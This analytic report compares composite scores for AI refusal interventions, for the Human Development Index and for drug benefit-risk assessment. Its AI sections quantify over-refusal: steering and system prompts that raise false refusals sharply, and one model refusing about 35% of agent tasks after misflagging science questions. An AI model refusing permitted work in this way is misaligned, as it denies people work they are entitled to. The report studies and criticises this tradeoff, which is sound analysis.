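| Equal average of the two error rates | 6.0% | 5.0% | better |
| XSTest wrong rate | 5.6% | 5.3% | better |
| F1, half of requests harmful | 0.938 | 0.951 | better |
| F1, one request in 1,000 harmful | 0.082 | 0.024 | worse |
| Share of all requests handled wrongly, one in 1,000 harmful | 2.0% | 8.0% | worse |

### 749 false refusals for each harmful answer

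If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful and 99,900 harmless ones. The intervention reduces harmful answers from 10 to 2 and increases false refusals from 1,998 to 7,992. It prevents 8 harmful answers and adds 5,994 false refusals, or about 749 for each harmful answer prevented.

This trade improves the equal average because the average gives one harmful answer the same weight as 999 false refusals. One percentage point is one answer among the 100 harmful requests but 999 refusals among the 99,900 harmless ones, and the average counts both points equally. The XSTest formula gives one harmful answer the weight of 799 false refusals, so the trade improves that score by a narrower margin.

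If a share p of requests is harmful, one harmful answer counts as much as (1 − p)/p false refusals in the equal average. When one request in 100 is harmful, that is 99 false refusals, and the intervention adds about 74 for each harmful answer it prevents. When one in 10,000 is harmful, the figures are 9,999 and about 7,500. The average after the intervention is 5% whatever the value of p, although the number of false refusals added per harmful answer prevented is about a hundred times higher in the second case.

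These figures assume that the error rates on a test hold for ordinary traffic. That assumption is usually wrong, because researchers pick harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones, and models rarely refuse everyday requests. Suppose only one harmless request in 20 resembles the test prompts and the others never trigger a refusal. The intervention then adds about 300 false refusals (37 for each harmful answer prevented) instead of 5,994. The harmful test prompts may be unrepresentative too, so a company needs to estimate both error rates from its own traffic.

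Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95% of sessions with its model Claude Fable 5 never trigger the classifiers that pass certain requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. If 4% of sessions did trigger them and one in 1,000 involved misuse, at least 39 of every 40 sessions that triggered them would belong to users with no harmful purpose. This would inconvenience those users less than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 still answers.

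### Steering a model to refuse more

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's activations and looked at which features were active when the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb. They then amplified candidate features on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

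For the main tests, they fixed this feature's activation at 10 or 12. They compared the results with those from a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety, and from a method that made the model pay more attention to those instructions. The table gives their results on the Wild Guard benchmark, with three new composite scores that run from 0 to 100. Two are means of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. The third, F1, assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

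| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | F1 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | **76.2** | 72.0 | 71.0 | 68.8% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 75.7 | **75.2** | 74.1 | 68.0% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 75.0 | 71.7 | **78.4** | 58.6% |
| Attention to system prompt | 91.6% | 56.4% | 67.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 56.3% |
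| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 63.8 | 47.6 | 72.6 | 36.0% |

Each composite ranks a different option first. The arithmetic mean puts the untouched model slightly ahead, the harmonic mean puts the system prompt first, and F1 puts the feature at 10 first and the untouched model last. F1 favours refusal here because it doesn't count harmless requests that the model answers. On this mix, a model that refused everything would have an F1 of 66.7, compared with 71.0 for the untouched model. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the untouched model would have the highest F1.

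None of these composites includes the damage to general ability. With the feature at 10, accuracy fell by 10 points on MMLU and by 12.5 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. At 12, it fell by 33 and 47 points respectively. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the drop came from wrong answers. Amplifying a feature related to philosophy also caused large losses, which suggests the damage comes from this kind of steering rather than from refusal.

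The system prompt tripled false refusals on Wild Guard but lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed nearly all of its downside. This fits the SteerScope results, where false refusal was an outlier among the side effects.

Averaging across benchmarks hides another difference. The system prompt caused fewer false refusals than the feature at 10 on Wild Guard (18.1% vs. 40.6%) but more on XSTest (55.2% vs. 36.4%). Their average false refusal rates are almost the same, at 36.7% and 38.5%. Someone choosing between them needs to know which benchmark is more like their users' requests.

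Steering had a better tradeoff on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. It raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and false refusals from 3.1% to 11.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 9 points. If these rates held for all traffic and one request in 1,000 were harmful, steering Llama would add about 435 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented, compared with about 1,070 for Phi-3 Mini with the feature at 10.

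O'Brien and colleagues recommend 10 for a balanced application and 12 where safety comes first. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is harmful, so that it doesn't damage answers to ordinary requests.

### A ratio favours small interventions

The *SteeringSafety* benchmark tested a similar method, which applies steering only when the prompt's activations resemble a reference pattern. This usually gave the best results against hallucination, with little additional change in other behaviors. It worked less well against social bias because the trigger also fired on many ordinary prompts.

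The benchmark doesn't measure false refusals. It also leaves out steering towards refusal, partly because earlier work found that adding a refusal vector made models refuse everything, and partly because the tested models already answered fewer than 5% of harmful prompts, which left little room for improvement. But its way of comparing the target effect with side effects could apply to any refusal intervention.

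Effectiveness is the improvement on the target behaviour divided by the largest improvement possible. Cutting harmful answers from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2% would count as 80% either way, although the first change prevents ten times as many. Entanglement, the measure of side effects, is the square root of the average squared change in the other scores. Squaring makes every change positive, so improvements count as side effects too.

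*SteeringSafety* also reports effectiveness divided by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when a method has little effect. For example, a method that achieves 2% of the possible improvement and shifts other scores by 0.2 points would get a ratio of 10, while one that achieves 60% and shifts them by 10 points would get 6. In the paper's results, the LAT method had a ratio of 8.4 on social bias in one model, although no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement in that area. A company that needs a large reduction in harmful answers should exclude methods that can't achieve it before comparing ratios.

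### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a safety-related request fully or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which trains the model to give as much help as the safety policy permits. For example, the model might explain in general terms how car thieves operate but give no instructions.

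During training, each response gets a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative can still score well on h. If a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.7 and s = 1, the second earns seven times as much.

The product ranks individual responses in the same order as an equally weighted geometric mean, so a high score on one measure can partly offset a low score on the other. A very helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.6) scores 0.6, far more than the flat refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but this reward heavily penalises only severe violations.

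The evaluation scored safety and helpfulness separately on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The prompts were sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning that the intent was unclear and the answer could be misused. Another model judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. Of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained to give safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses were rated slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

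Only safe responses got a helpfulness rating, on a scale where a flat refusal scores 1 and concrete alternatives score 3. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore doesn't mean that the model helped with more crimes. But the two models' averages can cover different prompts, because each average excludes that model's unsafe responses.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the controlled models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of responses safe with safe completions and 87% with refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

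GPT-5 was also safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A harmful answer rate counts all these answers equally, regardless of severity.

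A false refusal rate has the same limitation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model to make its refusals more constructive without changing which requests it refuses. This would help users, but it would not change the rate of harmful answers or false refusals.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards or model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the two errors, harmful answers and false refusals, separately. The table converts the card's harmless response rates into harmful answer rates. The API gives developers the model without a system prompt, while the Claude.ai app adds one with safety instructions.

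| Model | Harmful answers, API | False refusals, API | Harmful answers, app | False refusals, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |

On the API, Opus 4.8 gives the fewest harmful answers and Fable 5 the fewest false refusals. Opus 5 gives more of both than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the app, Sonnet 5 gives the fewest harmful answers and Opus 5 the fewest false refusals, so the ranking of the models depends on the system prompt.

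We can repeat the earlier calculation with real results from Opus 5. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, its app version would give 2.2 fewer harmful answers per 100,000 requests than its API version but about 380 more false refusals, or 173 for each harmful answer avoided. The system prompt may not account for the whole difference, because all the app results use the model's extended reasoning and only some of the API results do.

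Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that screen requests in production. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested both the classifier and the model on OR-Bench's hard subset. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. Anthropic's figure of 0.09% is much lower partly because its prompts were easier and partly because it covers only the model's own refusals, while users also encounter the classifier's blocks.

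Other Anthropic system cards describe tradeoffs in both directions. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

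OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so it ranks above them on these tests however the two measures are weighted. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. OpenAI built its main set of harmful test conversations around cases that existing models handled poorly, which may favour a new model, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

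Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports changes from the previous model instead of absolute rates. The main text safety measure is 1.17 percentage points worse than for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the summary describes unjustified refusals as low. Changes in both error rates would be enough to calculate the tradeoff between the two versions, but they don't show how often either version fails, so a buyer can't use them to compare Gemini with Claude or GPT.

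### How much is one harmful answer worth?

Some people object to any composite score that could approve more severely harmful answers in return for fewer false refusals. If a model's instructions helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the deaths would outweigh a very large number of annoyed users, so these critics would readily accept 749 false refusals to prevent such harm. Their argument is strong for catastrophic harms but much weaker for a request to write an insulting poem, because refusing 749 ordinary users to prevent one insult would be absurd.

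False refusals can also cause harm. A security engineer who can't get help fixing a flaw may leave customers exposed to attack, and someone worried about a friend's eating disorder may give up looking for advice. Yuan and colleagues point out that refusing everything related to dangerous biology would block many legitimate questions from students and researchers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Some of those refusals could have slowed useful research.

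A single weight for all harmful answers can't reflect that some are much worse than others. A company could instead measure harmful answers and false refusals separately for each topic, and accept many false refusals to prevent help with biological weapons but few to prevent rude jokes. It could also give the worst harms absolute priority, so that no reduction in false refusals would justify an increase in those harms.

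Better rules about what to block can reduce the tradeoff between stopping harmful requests and allowing legitimate ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need, but still blocked them in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. Compared with Fable 5's classifiers, the new ones blocked much less defensive work and caught nearly as many harmful requests.

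## The Human Development Index: what its weights and its mean imply

The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries by a composite of life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. For twenty years it was an arithmetic mean, so a high income could make up for poor schooling at a constant rate. UNDP switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit this substitution. The economist Martin Ravallion then calculated that the new formula implied a value of 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe.

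### How the index combines its parts

The formula in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) first rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Formula | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (H) | (L − 20) / 65, where L is life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years |
| Education (E) | Average of two parts: the schooling a child can expect ÷ 18, and the average schooling of adults ÷ 15 | 0 years | 18 and 15 years |
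| Income (I) | ln(Y/100) / ln(750), where Y is national income per person, adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP calls the end points goalposts. It takes the logarithm of income because it assumes that each additional dollar does less to expand what people can do. Income above $75,000 doesn't count.

The two ways of combining the dimensions are

old HDI = (H + E + I) / 3

new HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

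In 2010 UNDP also changed the goalposts and the measures of schooling and income. The table below isolates the effect of the mean by applying both formulas to the same figures from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*. The scores were calculated for this report.

| Country | Life expectancy | Income | H | E | I | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 74.5 | $20,753 | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
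| Brunei | 75.3 | $75,827 | 0.851 | 0.691 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.838 |

Brunei has the ninth-highest income in the world but much less schooling than Georgia. It scores slightly higher than Georgia under the arithmetic mean but lower under the geometric mean. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean reduces Brunei's score by almost 0.010 and Georgia's by less than 0.001. For comparison, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025.

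UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean inside the education score. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are trying to get every child into school, and UNDP thinks it right that progress with children can fully offset the gap among adults. Benin scores 0.578 for children and 0.213 for adults. A geometric mean of the two would lower its HDI from 0.515 to 0.495.

### What a year of life is worth

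The extra income needed to offset the loss of a year of life expectancy is another exchange rate, so it equals the partial derivative of the HDI with respect to L divided by its partial derivative with respect to Y.

For the arithmetic mean, these derivatives are 1/(3 × 65) and 1/(3 × Y × ln 750), so a year of life is worth

Y × ln(750) / 65 ≈ 0.102 × Y,

or about 10% of income in every country below the ceiling. For the geometric mean, they are HDI/[3(L − 20)] and HDI/[3Y × ln(Y/100)], so a year is worth

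Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20).

Under the geometric mean, a year of life is worth its value under the arithmetic mean multiplied by I/H, so it is worth less wherever a country's income score (I) is lower than its health score (H).

| Country | Income | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented country with a life expectancy of 50 | $200 | $20 (10.2% of income) | $5 (2.3%) |
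| Benin | $3,806 | $388 (10.2%) | $339 (8.9%) |
| Georgia | $20,753 | $2,114 (10.2%) | $2,032 (9.8%) |
| Kuwait | $56,612 | $5,766 (10.2%) | $5,941 (10.5%) |

For Brunei, no amount of extra income could make up for a lost year, because its income is already above the ceiling.

### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates the monetary value that the 2010 index implicitly placed on an extra year of life in each country. Zimbabwe, the poorest country, had the lowest value, at $0.51, or less than 0.3% of its income per person. A policy that raised income there by 52 cents per person but cut life expectancy by a year would have increased Zimbabwe's HDI. The next lowest value was $5.51, in Liberia. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000.

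Income per person was 460 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, but the value implicitly placed on an extra year of life was over 17,000 times higher. Switching to the geometric mean lowered that value in all but eight of the 169 countries.

The goalposts made the effect worse. A value below 0.3% of income means Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum UNDP used that year. For the invented country in the table, raising the minimum from $100 to $190 would reduce the value of a year from $4.62 to $0.34 under the geometric mean, but only from $20.37 to $18.39 under the arithmetic mean. Ravallion notes that different goalposts would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new mean.

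Schooling has the opposite problem. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. With Benin's current figures, raising adults' average schooling by one year would offset a loss of just over three years of life expectancy in the score.

Both the 51 cents and Brunei's lower rank result from the geometric mean, which UNDP chose because it rises most when the weakest dimension improves. Brunei's high income can't fully compensate for its schooling, which is its weakest dimension. Zimbabwe's weakest dimension was income, so a tiny gain in income could offset a large loss of health.

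### The reply from the index's authors

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, answered the critics in December 2010 in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the question was whether the new method made sense, not which countries it made look worse, and that the critics had given no normative reason to reject the principles behind it. He also thought the practical effect was small. According to the copy of his reply on PelicanWeb, Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

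Rodríguez, Klugman and Choi, who were all on the team behind the 2010 report, later defended the index in a journal article. *The human development index* is a published response to that article.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) reports that Rodríguez also called it "incorrect" to calculate the monetary value of a year of life from the HDI. Ravallion found this inconsistent, because Rodríguez agreed that the old index was flawed in assuming constant tradeoffs. Ravallion is right, because anyone who rejects the arithmetic mean on the grounds that a point of income always offsets a point of health is objecting to an exchange rate, and the geometric mean has exchange rates too.

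Rodríguez is more convincing about what the low values mean. A dollar matters far more to someone living on less than a dollar a day, so a year of life should be worth fewer dollars in Zimbabwe than in Norway. But the index also valued a year of life at a smaller share of income in Zimbabwe (under 0.3%) than in rich countries (about 10%), which is much harder to defend.

The strange exchange rates have affected the rankings less. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared the 2010 HDI with alternatives that Ravallion had suggested and found that they ranked countries in mostly the same order. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that the indices Ravallion preferred had more sensible tradeoffs, while the HDI produced more sensible rankings. Both can be true, because a ranking compares countries that may be far apart, whereas an exchange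 rate describes a small change in one country, so a formula can rank countries well and still be a poor target.

### What the handbook asks developers to publish

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warn in their handbook on composite indicators that weights are exchange rates, not measures of importance. The HDI gives each dimension a weight of one third, but that weight alone doesn't show that one year of life expectancy is worth 10% of income under the arithmetic mean. If UNDP raised the index's minimum life expectancy from 20 to 40 years, a year would be worth 14.7% of income, even though the weight would still be one third.

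Equal weights are also a choice, as the OECD points out, and may only mean that the developers had no evidence for anything else. For developers who want weights to express importance, the handbook suggests aggregation methods that don't allow compensation. These methods count only which option is better on each criterion, not by how much, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40. With two equally weighted criteria, any two interventions on the Pareto front would tie.

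The handbook recommends that developers test how much their results depend on their decisions. They should vary which indicators they include, how they fill in missing data, how they normalise, which weights they use and which mean they take, and also allow for errors in the data. Each country then gets a range of plausible ranks instead of a single one. A sensitivity analysis also measures how much of the variation comes from each decision. In 2008 very few developers mentioned this uncertainty.

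Unlearning benchmarks could do the same with almost no extra work. Open-MMUnlearning, for example, could print "1" beside MIP-Editor and "1–5" beside GD to show their ranks under the different means and utility scales. Readers would learn much more from these ranks than from two identical scores. A test with random weights, like SteerScope's, covers only one of the decisions on the OECD's list.

### Weights and influence

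Even a weight that everyone accepts may not have the effect they expect. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measured each component's influence by how much the variation in the index would shrink, on average, if that component were the same for everyone. When the relationship between the component and the index is linear, this equals their squared correlation.

Their example is a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either. The influence of publications is then 23%, compared with 66% for each of the other two. The dean has told everyone that the three count equally, but staff who teach well tend to gain from administration as well, so teaching matters almost three times as much as research. (The percentages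 can add up to more than 100 because correlated components share influence.)

In the 2009 HDI, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income and for life expectancy, but all four indicators had an influence of about 80%, because countries that did well on one generally did well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The three dimensions of the 2010 HDI were also well balanced, and would have been with an arithmetic mean.

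The problem is more serious when one component tends to fall as another rises. The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight, two sevenths, to the sustainable use of resources and to "Sustainable World", but their influence on the index was 67% and 9%. Paruolo and colleagues calculated that weights of 0.16 and 0.41 would have made the two equally influential, as the developers intended. For four other indices, including the 2009 HDI, no set of positive weights could have given the components their stated importance.

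Behaviour interventions usually involve criteria that conflict. The next table gives the squared correlation between each of the three Open-MMUnlearning scores and their arithmetic mean, in which each score has a weight of one third, calculated from the published figures.

| Methods compared | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0% | 83% | 35%, in the wrong direction |
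| Without GA and SMFA, which lost most of their utility | 33% | 20% | 0% |

Across all ten methods, forget quality has no linear relationship with the composite, although forgetting is the purpose of the interventions. Methods with higher robustness tend to have lower composites, mainly because GA has the best robustness and almost no utility. Without the two failed methods, forget quality affects the order most and robustness hardly affects it. Ten methods are too few to support general conclusions about unlearning, but the table shows that a component's influence on the composite depends on which methods are compared, so developers can't set it in advance by choosing weights.

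### Benefit of the doubt

If nobody can agree on weights, one solution is to let each option have the weights that suit it best. Economists call this benefit-of-the-doubt weighting. For each option k with scores x, a program finds the weights w that maximise

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and no option in the comparison would score above 1 with the same weights. An option gets 1 if some set of weights puts it first. If it gets 0.9, another option beats it even under the weights that favour it most.

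This is appealing for countries, because a government that has put health before income can't complain that the index reflects someone else's priorities. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues add in *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators* that the result doesn't depend on units of measurement, so developers can skip normalisation. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) warn that other subjective decisions still affect the results.

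The method's main weakness is that an option can get the top score by excelling at only one thing. If we applied it to the three HDI dimensions, all nine countries with incomes above $75,000, including Brunei, would tie for first place because each could put all its weight on income. The scores are also hard to compare, since each country has its own weights.

The consequences are worse for unlearning. In Open-MMUnlearning, GD, MIP-Editor, UNDIAL and GA would all score 1, with GA's weight on robustness. SMFA would score 0.92, although both it and GA severely damaged the model.

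Limits on the weights can prevent this. If utility had to receive at least 22% of the weight, GA could no longer come first. But somebody then has to choose the limit, which brings back part of the disagreement the method was meant to avoid. Developers can also ask the people making the decision what weights they would use, as researchers have done in drug approval.

### Countries can't be tuned in hours

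Countries sometimes aim for a better HDI. Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, reports that Brunei uses the index to measure its quality of life and wants to be among the world's top ten nations by 2035. Unlike a researcher tuning a model, Brunei can't try 14 versions and publish the one that scores best. It will need years to build schools and train teachers, and the public would notice if it sacrificed their health along the way.

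If the HDI trades one component for another at an odd rate, this may never affect anyone unless a government acts on it. But a program that tunes a model to raise a composite score acts on that rate at every step, so a mistake in the formula carries over into the model. AxBench chooses steering strengths by a composite score, and OpenUnlearning ran 27 tuning trials for each method.

Suppose a team tunes a steering method on the geometric mean of target effect and quality. At a low strength, the method scores 10 on target effect and 90 on quality. Raising the target effect to 11 would make up for a loss of 8 points of quality. This is the Zimbabwe problem again, in which a small gain in the weakest score offsets a much larger loss in another. The search would favor the new setting, and the team would see only that the composite had gone up. Before tuning, the team should therefore calculate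 the exchange rate at several points between the weakest and strongest settings, and change the formula if any rate is unacceptable.

The HDI's fixed goalposts would also work well for scoring model interventions. UNDP's income ceiling stops rich countries from raising their scores by getting richer, and a cap at the retrained model's score would stop unlearning methods from raising theirs by forgetting too much. Questionable weights are a bigger problem for model interventions than for the HDI. The four indicators in the 2009 index had correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, so most reasonable weights gave similar rankings. In model interventions, target effect and quality usually conflict, so the weights determine which setting the search selects.

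## Drug approval: weighing benefits against harms

Like a behaviour intervention, a drug has a target effect and side effects, and regulators have decades of experience in weighing one against the other. The European and American regulators have both considered scoring drugs with weighted formulas, but chose structured tables and written judgement for routine decisions.

### Two regulators and their tables

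The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, began a project in 2009 to make its assessments more consistent, more transparent and easier to audit, according to its *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014). Pignatti's *EMA benefit/risk project* describes the aim as a switch from implicit to explicit decisions.

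In field tests, small teams of assessors built multi-criteria models for five drugs then under review, each in less than a working day. On average, they rated the exercise above their usual process on all 20 survey questions, but EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) recommends a full model mainly for difficult or contentious cases. Its more general tool is the effects table, which lists each important effect with its unit, the results and the remaining doubts. This shortened example, for the thyroid cancer drug vandetanib, comes from EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014).

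| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grows or the patient dies | 19.3 months | 30.5 months | No clear effect on overall survival, perhaps because it was too early to tell |
| Tumours shrink substantially | 13% | 45% | Few patients without a certain mutation, who may benefit less |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% | Follow-up was short for a drug that patients take for a long time |
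| Serious heart-rhythm changes | 1.0% | 13.4% | More serious heart problems might appear later |
| Severe infections | 36.4% | 49.8% | Same short follow-up |

The table has no total, so assessors must decide for themselves whether 11 more months are worth the added risk to the heart. EMA's drug committee tried the format on nine products in 2013. *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* (Kouroumalis, 2019) lists it as part of the committee's assessment template.

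The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began work on a framework in 2009. The version in FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) has four rows: the condition, current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion. Companies may submit quantitative models, which can inform the decision but don't determine it.

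The FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) explains why the agency avoided weights. The agency considered the judgements behind them "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and warned that a complex model would obscure a regulator's reasoning. It also argued that such models work best for yes-or-no decisions, while many approvals come with conditions. The FDA can limit a drug to the patients who benefit most, require a warning, or approve a lower dose that keeps most of the benefit with less harm. For a language model, the equivalent of a lower dose is a lower steering strength.

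### Scoring natalizumab

A European research consortium, IMI PROTECT, tested weighted scoring on drugs that regulators had already judged. One was natalizumab, which reduces relapses in multiple sclerosis but occasionally leads to PML, a brain infection that can kill or severely disable. *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* (Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) compared it with a placebo and two older drugs on 11 criteria.

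They first gave each criterion a value function, which converts a measurement into a value. For most criteria, this was a straight line from 0, if every patient has the harmful event, to 100, if none does. The hundredth case of an infection therefore counts as much as the first. Nixon and colleagues point out that a regulator could instead give no value to any rate above an acceptable limit.

Two representatives of an MS patients' organisation then supplied weights. The simpler of two scoring methods multiplies each weight by the difference in the share of patients affected, then adds the results. Positive numbers favour natalizumab. The contributions in this table are calculated from the published weights and differences, and they add up to the published totals.

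| Event | Weight | Fewer cases per 100 patients than placebo | Contribution | Fewer cases per 100 patients than interferon | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 3.9 | 26 | 1.014 | 17 | 0.663 |
| Worsening disability | 5.6 | 12 | 0.672 | 3 | 0.168 |
| Infusion or injection reaction | 2.8 | −5.6 | −0.157 | 7.6 | 0.213 |
| Flu-like reaction | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0.231 |
| Signs of liver damage | 11.2 | −1 | −0.112 | −1 | −0.112 |
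| PML | 55.9 | −0.15 | −0.084 | −0.15 | −0.084 |
| Serious herpes infection | 6.7 | −1 | −0.067 | −1 | −0.067 |
| Allergic reaction | 1.1 | −5 | −0.055 | −5 | −0.055 |
| Seizure | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.056 |
| **Total** | | | **1.211** | | **1.013** |

Natalizumab scores higher than both. PML has more than half of the weight but lowers the score by only 0.084, about half as much as infusion reactions do, because it is rare. Avoiding flu-like reactions contributes more to natalizumab's advantage over interferon than slowing disability does.

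Some of the implied exchange rates are hard to believe. Under the weights, one patient's worsening disability is only as bad as two injection reactions. The representatives compared each of these with PML rather than directly with each other, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that people struggle to judge how much worse a rare catastrophe is than a common nuisance. They also warn that patients may underrate harms they haven't experienced.

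However, natalizumab still beats the placebo under large changes in the weight on PML. The representatives treated one case of PML as equal to 10 cases of worsening disability. With the figures in the table, it would have to equal about 154 before the placebo came out ahead. At the original weight, the rate of PML would have to rise from 0.15% to about 2.3%. Nixon and colleagues ran a similar test with their fuller model, and natalizumab stayed ahead even when they doubled the rate and multiplied the weight by six.

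The sixfold weight comes from natalizumab's withdrawal from the American market. Its makers withdrew the drug in 2005 after the first cases of PML, and it returned the next year. IMI-PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* uses the rate of PML at the time of the withdrawal to derive an implied weight on PML of 3.2, compared with the 0.54 that the representatives gave. At the implied weight, one case of PML counts as much as about 60 cases of worsening disability.

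This is the best reply to the FDA's objection to weights, since a decision made without them still implied a rate of exchange between benefits and harms. But the number needs careful interpretation, because those who withdrew the drug may have feared many more cases would follow.

The choice of measurement mattered more than modest changes in the weights. The table counts patients who had at least one relapse, which gives a difference of 0.26 per patient. The fuller model counts every relapse over two years, which raises the difference to 0.99 (0.47 with natalizumab and 1.46 with placebo) and almost quadruples the benefit from preventing relapses. By comparison, Nixon and colleagues varied each weight by only 20% in their main sensitivity test.

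### Swing weighting, step by step

The Human Development Index weights its three dimensions equally. Nixon and colleagues instead used swing weighting, in which people compare specific improvements.

1. Imagine that every criterion is at its worst level. Choose the one you would most want to move to its best level, then rank the others in the same way.
2. Give the top swing 100 points and score the others in proportion. The representatives gave 100 to avoiding worsening disability and 70 to avoiding a relapse.
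3. If there are many criteria, do this within small groups, then compare the top swing from each group. Avoiding PML got 100, and avoiding worsening disability got 10. Avoiding a relapse was worth 70% of that, so it got 7.
4. Divide each number by the total. The 11 numbers add up to 179, so PML gets 100/179, or 55.9%.
5. Check the results against concrete cases. The representatives were asked how many patients would have to avoid worsening disability to make up for one case of PML.

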